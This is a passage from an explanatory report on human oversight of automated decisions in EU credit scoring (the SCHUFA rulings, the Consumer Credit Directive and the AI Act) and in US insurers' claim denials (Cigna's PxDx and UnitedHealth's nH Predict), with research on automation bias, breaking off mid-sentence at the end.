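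The judges also wanted to close a loophole that would have kept OQ from getting a useful explanation, despite having a right to one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything. The bank would have to, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The CJEU also confirmed the regulators' view that Article 22 is a prohibition and applies even if nobody objects.

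Suppose Jana's bank now replies that a loan officer refused her and the software only advised him. That no longer settles her case against SCHUFA, because SCHUFA's own automated decision came earlier, when it produced the score. The officer's conduct is still evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score. If he often lends to people with low scores after reading their bank statements, the bank doesn't draw strongly on them, and Article 22 doesn't cover the scoring. If he follows the score 98 times out of 100, the bank probably does draw strongly on it, though the court gave no percentage.

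Oddly, SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. A score can count as a decision rather than advice if the bank always follows it, and SCHUFA may not know whether the bank does. The loophole arises only when one company produces the score and another decides on the loan, so it doesn't apply to lenders that calculate their own scores. A bank with its own model can explain it, so the bank may still argue that genuine review by an officer takes its refusals outside Article 22, as the Amsterdam court accepted for one of Uber's drivers.

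The judgment still allows credit scores, but SCHUFA needs one of Article 22's exceptions to produce scores that lenders rely on heavily. One exception is a national law with suitable safeguards, which must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's existing provision qualified, because it regulated how companies used scores but not how agencies produced them.

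Germany responded with a new provision, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, supported the aim of legal certainty but argued in February that the draft failed to provide it. It objected in particular to a blanket ban on using address data. The earlier provision had allowed agencies to use addresses if they also used other data and notified the person.

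### Proving that the score mattered

Jana can't see how the bank reached its decision, so it matters a great deal who has to prove that the bank relied on her score. German courts disagreed about this for almost three years.

The appeal court OLG München (2025) held that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere production of a score. A claimant must set out specifically that a lender or other business based its decision in her case wholly or largely on the score. Courts that put this burden on claimants have a fair argument, since SCHUFA can't see into the bank's process any better than the applicant can. But the bank has all the evidence and isn't being sued.

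Some lower courts were more generous to claimants. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless the evidence shows otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a similar ruling by the regional court in Bamberg, which based its conclusion on SCHUFA's business model and letters from banks. The Bamberg court accepted that a score can play the determining role without being the only reason for a refusal.

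On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled that if SCHUFA transmits a score and the bank immediately refuses credit, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. The applicant therefore no longer needs the bank's internal memos to prove the connection. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule.

The presumption helps Jana because her refusal came seconds after the score, too quickly for a person to have checked her file. SCHUFA could probably try to rebut it, for example with evidence from the bank that her income was too low whatever her score. An applicant whose bank takes three weeks to answer will find it harder to rely on the presumption.

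### What the agency has to explain

A phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked the agency for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should give her, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor.

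According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it scored can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm alone isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

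A sentence of that kind would be more useful to Jana than the formula. If SCHUFA writes that her score would have been much higher without an unpaid phone bill from 2024, she will see at once that something is wrong. But SCHUFA can't tell her whether the higher score would have got her the loan, because only the bank knows its cut-off, so she needs an answer from the bank too.

Agencies can still invoke trade secrets, but they must then give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. They can't simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA did when OQ asked about the weights. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

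National courts soon applied the ruling. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. That November, the Wiesbaden administrative court ruled on the case of a consumer whose loan application had failed after SCHUFA scored them at 85.96 percent. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court found that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind the score, and required the data protection authority to enforce this.

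The Bundesgerichtshof then ruled that people can demand a deeper explanation of how their credit score was calculated only after the score has put them at a disadvantage. FAZ's *BGH-Urteil* reports that courts must not make this disadvantage too hard to show. Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026) describes the four parallel cases, in which consumers wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated their scores. SCHUFA had already given them their stored data and the scores it had sent out over the past twelve months, with the types of data used and the default risk attached to each. The court partly overturned the appeal judgments and sent the cases back.

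Hubrig objects that the ruling turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage afterwards. She is right that people should not have to lose a flat or a loan before they can learn how a score works. But this matters less for an error like Jana's, because anyone can ask SCHUFA for the data it stores about them without first being refused anything. Jana could have found the phone bill in October, though she could not have demanded a full account of the weights then. A flaw in the weights, such as an excessive penalty for moving house often, can hurt thousands of people whose files contain no mistakes.

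In Austria, a credit agency asked the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, whether the right to an explanation has to concern a concrete decision, or whether it is enough that the agency might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The court referred to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment when it considered the question in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

SCHUFA changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new score uses twelve criteria, and SCHUFA advertises it as more transparent, but vzbv was still collecting complaints about its transparency in June. A simpler score should make individual explanations easier to produce, but an applicant still has to check her file to find a wrong entry.

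### A person on request

Correcting the SCHUFA file could take weeks, and Jana wants the loan now. She has a quicker remedy against the bank under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) records that member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025. Germany missed that deadline, and its bill was still in parliament in April 2026. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, nine days before Jana's application.

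Article 18 of the directive applies when a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then obtain human intervention from the lender, which consists of three things:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing;
- a chance to give her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

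When the lender refuses an application, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and that she can contest the decision.

The directive applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid a review by arguing that an employee took part, as a company can argue under Article 22. If the bank's software calculated Jana's risk and an officer then confirmed the refusal, she can still have the case reviewed.

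The refusal stands while the review is pending, and the software can continue to process other applications in seconds. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a week and refuses 3,000, and 5 percent of the refused applicants ask for a review that takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a week, which one or two employees could handle. If an officer had to examine every refusal before it was sent, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, and all 3,000 applicants would have to wait longer for an answer, even though most of the refusals would be correct.

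Most of the saving comes from refused applicants who don't request a review. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 refusals are mistakes, and 45 of the 150 people who request a review were wrongly refused. Even if the reviewers catch all 45 errors, 255 wrong refusals remain. The bank could reduce that number by looking for a common cause whenever it reverses a refusal. If several reversals involve debts owed by someone else with the applicant's name, it can check its other recent refusals for the same problem.

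Jana asks for a review on Monday and attaches a letter from the phone company confirming that she has never owed it anything. An officer can now recalculate her risk without the bill. The officer can't approve the loan just because she seems reliable, since the directive lets a bank lend only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. But the review achieves nothing if the bank's policy forbids lending to anyone whose SCHUFA score is too low, as with a fixed rating cut-off at Uber.

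Article 18 doesn't say how many days the bank may take. A week's delay probably does little harm to an applicant who wants a new computer, but it could matter a lot to one whose landlord is waiting for a deposit.

### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR and the directive give rights to people like Jana, while the AI Act mostly regulates the system before anyone applies for credit. The Act treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*, and it divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. SCHUFA would be the provider of an AI scoring system it sells. A bank that buys a scoring system is its deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer. A simple points table written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act, but the GDPR still covers it.

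Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists what those people must be able to do. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table applies both articles to a lender's scoring system.

| The overseer must be able to | The provider could supply | The lender could arrange |
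|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect malfunctions | Error rates for groups such as the self-employed, and an alert when refusals jump | Training, and someone who reads the alerts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning, and a screen that shows the evidence before the score | Enough time per case to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | The main factors behind each score | Access to the applicant's documents |
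| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A working override function | Permission to use it without a manager's approval |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop control | Someone on duty, and another way to process applications |

The bank and its software provider need each other's cooperation. A loan officer can override a credit score only if the provider's software accepts the change and the bank allows officers to make it.

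The Act is less clear about whether the lender has to oversee the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary published in In Principle by the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners, points out that no provision says so directly. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and sets requirements for the people who oversee the system. A bank could argue that the requirements for overseers apply only if it chooses to have oversight. The commentary rejects that reading because the provider's instructions must include oversight measures and the bank must follow them. It also relies on Article 27, which requires certain deployers, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, to describe how they carry out human oversight. The commentary's interpretation is more convincing, because a duty to choose qualified overseers would make little sense if the bank could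 choose to have none.

A lender can't escape the high-risk rules just by putting an employee between the software and the applicant. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites draft European Commission guidelines on one of the exceptions to the high-risk category. Under those guidelines, adding a person who cannot in practice overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the category.

### Why nobody has to approve every loan

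Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to override an output, not that a person confirm each one. The Act requires individual confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for credit if they had wanted loan officers to confirm every refusal.

In Principle argues that the right kind of oversight depends on whether the firm can undo the result. Its example is software that watches students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student can't get the lost time back, so a person should examine each case first. Where a firm can reverse an output, the commentary would allow it to review only selected cases afterwards, such as contested ones. It also recommends checking a sample of the rest.

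A loan refusal is usually reversible, because the bank can still lend Jana the money next week. But if she needed the loan to secure a flat and the landlord has chosen someone else, a later approval won't get her the flat. A lender that knows about such a deadline has good reason to have a person review the application before refusing it. For ordinary loans, it can let the software answer immediately and have staff monitor refusal rates, examine samples and handle objections.

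Instant lenders have to satisfy both the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank with excellent monitoring under the AI Act could still break the GDPR by making solely automated credit refusals without a valid exception.

### Fraud checks

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the high-risk credit category excludes AI systems used to detect financial fraud. If the bank refused Jana because its software suspected identity theft, it would therefore not owe her the oversight that Articles 14 and 26 require for a credit score.

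The Act's preamble refers to fraud-detection systems that EU law provides for, which suggests a reason for the exclusion, though the preamble doesn't argue for it. Banks have to look for fraud, and lawmakers may not have wanted to slow them down. Fraud checks also have to work before the money leaves the bank, and a thief could use a detailed explanation to pass the next check.

These are good reasons for acting quickly and keeping some details secret, but weaker reasons for having no trained overseer, because an honest applicant loses the same loan whether the software wrongly flags her income or her identity. Uber's drivers had the same problem with false fraud alarms. Jana keeps her rights under Article 22, which has no general exception for fraud. The exclusion also shouldn't apply when a bank uses a fraud score to predict whether she will repay, since the system is then assessing her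 creditworthiness.

### Can a technical standard define effective oversight?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can hardly verify whether a person can really override the system. The regulator can check that the bank appointed and trained someone, but it can learn little from this about whether that person would notice Jana's phone bill.

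In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find a similar weakness in the rule on automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and management also affect it. It is hard to prove that the bias distorted a decision, partly because nobody may know what the correct decision would have been.

A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have. If a loan officer confirms 1,000 automated refusals, the bank will never learn how many were mistakes.

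Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows an official *harmonised standard*, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The provider may use other methods, but must then itself show that they are good enough.

A standard could measure how well officers catch at least some kinds of error. A bank could mix test files with known factual mistakes, such as a namesake's debt or a misread income figure, into its officers' ordinary work. If they noticed 150 out of 200, their detection rate would be 75 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The standard could require a minimum rate and specify how often to repeat the test. The test would show whether officers read the files, but not whether they make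 good judgments about applicants with unusual careers, because those files have no agreed answer.

The test would have to take place at the bank. With the same software, officers might have a detection rate of 75 percent when they have ten minutes per file and 20 percent when they have one, so a provider's laboratory result is a poor guide to performance at a lender with a heavy workload. That limits what even a well-written product standard can do. Bauer would rather have the provider promise a large payment if the human safeguard fails. A promise to the bank would not necessarily help Jana, who isn't a party to that contract.

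The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. Their joint committee has been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The work fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 the two bodies changed their procedures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard creates the presumption only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, lenders can use a draft as guidance but have no official benchmark for oversight. The criticism therefore holds for the Act itself, and a standard could answer only part of it.

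### The move to December 2027

The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment published on 24 July and in force from 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Problems with the standards contributed to the delay, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and similar specifications were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose a fixed date instead. Companies can plan around it, but they will have to comply even if the standard on human oversight isn't ready.

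The sixteen-month delay also affects which systems the rules will cover. Orrick explains that systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date. A bank could install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's oversight duties, as long as it makes no such change. But lenders update their models as incomes, prices and borrowers' behaviour change, so the exemption may not last long if regulators treat retraining a model on new data as a substantial modification.

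If Jana applies for another loan in January 2028, she can still demand an explanation from SCHUFA and a review by the bank. The AI Act may also entitle her to a trained overseer with a working override, depending on how old the bank's software is and what the bank has changed since December.

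## Insurance claims signed off by doctors in seconds

In many American states, a doctor working for a health insurer must review a claim and sign the denial before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. This rule is older and, on paper, stricter than the one for European banks, which can refuse a loan first and have someone review the refusal afterwards. Yet doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, reportedly signed hundreds of thousands of denials in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients have sued Cigna over that system and UnitedHealth over a different one, and the courts have not yet decided most of the facts.

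### A list of approved diagnoses

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, signed the refusal letter. ProPublica told his story in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal records and interviews with former employees.

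Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to ProPublica, it worked like this:

1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for a particular test or treatment.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor's office sent Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
3. Software compared the codes with the list and flagged any mismatch.
4. A medical director signed the resulting denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

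"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

The documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, they took doctors about 100 hours. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At three minutes per claim, that would have taken about three years of full-time work.

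Cigna used to pay many of these bills without question. A traditional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as the test. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and it later did so. A company presentation estimated that with this change Cigna would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A traditional review would have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost very little.

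### Cigna's answer

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It pays 94 percent of the claims automatically, and the denials make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Patients have already had the treatment, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied claim but can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna says the savings go to employers and other clients, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

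Cigna also disputes the description of its doctors' work. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

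Some of this is a fair correction. If the 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims PxDx handled, the software paid about 4.7 million others without making anyone wait for a doctor. But the argument about the word "algorithm" matters little to a patient. Software applied a fixed rule to van Terheyden's codes, and the dispute is about whether a doctor then did anything more.

### The ruling on pushing the button

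Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the PxDx algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

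The judge has not found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. By contrast, the Amsterdam court that called Uber's human involvement little more than symbolic had weighed evidence from both sides.

The judge did look at evidence on one point, whether PxDx had processed the plaintiffs' claims. He found that it had never processed those of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. A Cigna medical officer had said that PxDx denials come with a separate letter, and these three had received none. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. The plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its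 duties to plan members and California's law on unfair competition.

Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the parties agreed on new deadlines in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), subject to the judge's approval. By 29 October 2026, the plaintiffs would ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the two sides would exchange arguments about that request until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Healthcare Dive describes a similar suit in Connecticut on behalf of patients nationwide. Cigna calls that suit baseless.

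### A forecast that became a target

The UnitedHealth case concerns patients who were still receiving care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal health insurance for older Americans, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into rehabilitation. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of Lokken's care, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

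UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, the tool at issue. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to end coverage. They also allege that the company limited how far employees could deviate from the predictions, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports. UnitedHealth says the tool is merely "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

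Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, staff had almost no room for judgment. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's.

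No court has decided whether the software or UnitedHealth's clinicians made these decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). On 9 March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents about its claims process (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, when the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

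### The alleged 90 percent error rate

News stories often report a 90 percent error rate for nH Predict. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

Suppose UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials. With an appeal rate of 0.2 percent and a reversal rate of 90 percent, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. An appeal can also succeed because the patient's doctor sends records that the insurer didn't have.

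The 0.2 percent figure may not be specific to nH Predict, because PBS News Hour reported the same share from federal data on more than 49 million denials by American insurers in 2021.

The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative. Potter reports that these plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and that more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed at least 9.6 percent of all their denials, or about 307,000. The number of mistaken denials is probably higher, since some patients who didn't appeal were probably wrongly denied too.

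Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, and van Terheyden's experience suggests why. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few people would persist that long over $350. As with Uber's fraud accusations, only an independent check of a random sample, including unappealed denials, would show the real error rate.

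### What California requires

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains that under the law, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. An older California provision, which the court applied in the Cigna case, already allowed only a competent clinician to deny or modify a request on medical grounds.

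The law also requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer's software must use individual information too, and may not rely solely on group data. So an insurer could not end a Californian's care just because similar patients had gone home after 19 days. The law covers any "other software tool" as well as AI, so Cigna's argument that PxDx isn't an algorithm would not exempt it from these rules.

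The statute that SB 1120 amended also gives an insurer five business days to decide on an ordinary request before or during treatment, 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger, and 30 days for a claim after treatment. The time generally runs from when the insurer has the information it needs. These limits protect patients from delay but still leave a doctor far more than 1.2 seconds. Whether the doctor can use that time depends on how many other claims the insurer assigns them.

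Other states have similar rules. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgment. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Maryland had an older law requiring insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply.

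SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum review time, but it lets regulators check what insurers do. It includes disclosure duties and compliance reviews, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The California Department of Insurance issued guidance in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). The law doesn't cover many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal rules also govern Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California.

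To measure the law's effect, researchers could compare medical denials and how long patients waited for an answer before and after January 2025, in plans that the law covers and plans that it doesn't. Californian insurers denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That overall rate is a weaker test because insurers also deny claims for reasons such as a missing code, which the law's medical rules don't cover.

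### Why the signature meant so little

If ProPublica's documents are accurate, even conscientious medical directors at Cigna could not have reviewed these claims properly. Reviewing 300,000 claims at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or about 45 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

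The doctors had too little information, so more time alone would not have solved the problem. Even by Cigna's account, they saw mainly the codes and the coverage policy, which the software had already compared. A doctor looking at van Terheyden's claim could confirm that his diagnosis was not on the list, but would have needed the medical record to learn about his bone pain.

Presenting claims in batches made it even harder for doctors to disagree. Cigna says it sent a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. If one click denies all 50, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, because a doctor who doubts a single claim has to stop and remove it from the batch. The insurer could instead show one claim at a time and have the doctor enter a reason for each denial. This would be slower,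 but it would make the doctor look at each claim.

The two companies reportedly put different kinds of pressure on their staff. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. These scorecards reward speed, although Cigna may be right that it offers no incentive to deny claims. UnitedHealth's alleged 1 percent target is worse, because it penalises employees for reaching a different result from the software.

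A count of signed denials also can't show what a doctor examined. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were still questioning witnesses about reviews that had supposedly taken seconds. A log of which records the doctor opened, for how long, and why they agreed with the software would have settled much of the argument. It would also have let Cigna's managers notice the problem long before a journalist did.

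### Automatic approvals and human denials

As Cigna describes it, PxDx software paid the claims that matched, and a doctor decided the rest. This design is sensible because it has a doctor review the claims where a mistake hurts the patient most, and it keeps most of the speed. With 5 million claims over two months, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 833,000 hours. Reviewing only the 300,000 proposed denials would take 50,000 hours, and the other 94 percent of claims would still go through immediately.

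Cigna could probably have afforded to have a doctor spend ten minutes on each proposed denial. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, each review costs $25. If each denial saves $135, as Cigna expected for the nerve test, review pays for itself as long as doctors uphold more than about 19 percent (25/135) of the proposed denials. If they uphold fewer, the software is flagging so many valid claims that the insurer would spend less by paying every flagged claim than by reviewing them.

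The calculation changes if the doctor has to request medical records and a nurse has to sort them. At $300 per review, the insurer loses money even if every denial is correct. A strict rule on human review would then lead insurers to pay most small claims automatically, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014. Patients would gain, but employers and people who pay premiums would fund some useless tests.

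For patients still in treatment, the insurer also has to decide whether to keep paying until a clinician has examined the case. If a day of rehabilitation costs $400 and the review takes two days, the insurer risks $800 by paying, whereas a patient with a broken leg who is wrongly sent home may fall and break the other one.

The rule must also define a denial broadly enough to include partial approvals. When a doctor requests 60 days of care and the software approves 19, the insurer could record that as an approval. The patient has lost 41 days, so a person should review the decision. California's older provision covers this case because it applies to anyone who would "deny or modify" a request.

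The design's main weakness is that nobody checks the approvals. A patient has a reason to complain about a wrongful denial, but neither the patient nor the doctor has much reason to report a wrongful payment. When an employer funds its own health plan, it pays for the insurer's mistakes. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees in their self-funded plans (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*).

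Doctors' offices can also learn from automatic approval which codes to use. Cigna says that a denied claim can be resubmitted with an updated diagnosis code and then paid automatically. Often the new code will correct an error. But an office that learns one of the more than 200 diagnoses accepted for a vitamin D test could start using it for every patient, and software that checks only the code would not detect this.

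An insurer can look for such mistakes without delaying payments by having someone check a random sample afterwards. Reviewing 1,000 approved claims at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If reviewers find 30 wrongful payments, the error rate is about 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Across 4.7 million approvals averaging $200, wrongful payments would total roughly $28 million, enough to justify a closer look at the doctors' offices and codes responsible. The insurer should check the few very large payments before the money goes out, since a hospital may be slow to return it.

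## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Cigna's doctors reportedly spent about a second on each claim, so their record shows little about what a reviewer with enough time could do. Researchers have studied that question in laboratories, in companies that hire service workers and at a child-protection hotline. They found that reviewers catch some of a machine's errors but also overturn some of its correct outputs. Whether review helps depends on how good the machine is and on what information the reviewer has that the machine doesn't.

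Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. The first is *automation bias*, or trusting the machine too much, which leads to errors of omission and commission. A loan officer makes an error of omission if she misses a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm. She makes an error of commission if she confirms the software's refusal of an applicant based on a namesake's debt, even though the correct records are open in front of her. The second is *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore its advice, even when it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Lending and hiring depend on such forecasts, so a loan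 officer may distrust the software more than its critics assume.

### How well people and machines decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides a difference in performance by the standard deviation so that different tasks can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

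| Performance of people and AI together, compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

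A lender would therefore probably make better decisions if it gave a good model to officers who now decide every loan, but worse ones if it gave officers the final decision over a model that already decides better than they do. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results apply to a human in the loop and provide little evidence about someone who monitors a running system.

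In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with help from AI that was 73 percent accurate at both. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

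A little algebra shows why the machine's accuracy matters so much. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if

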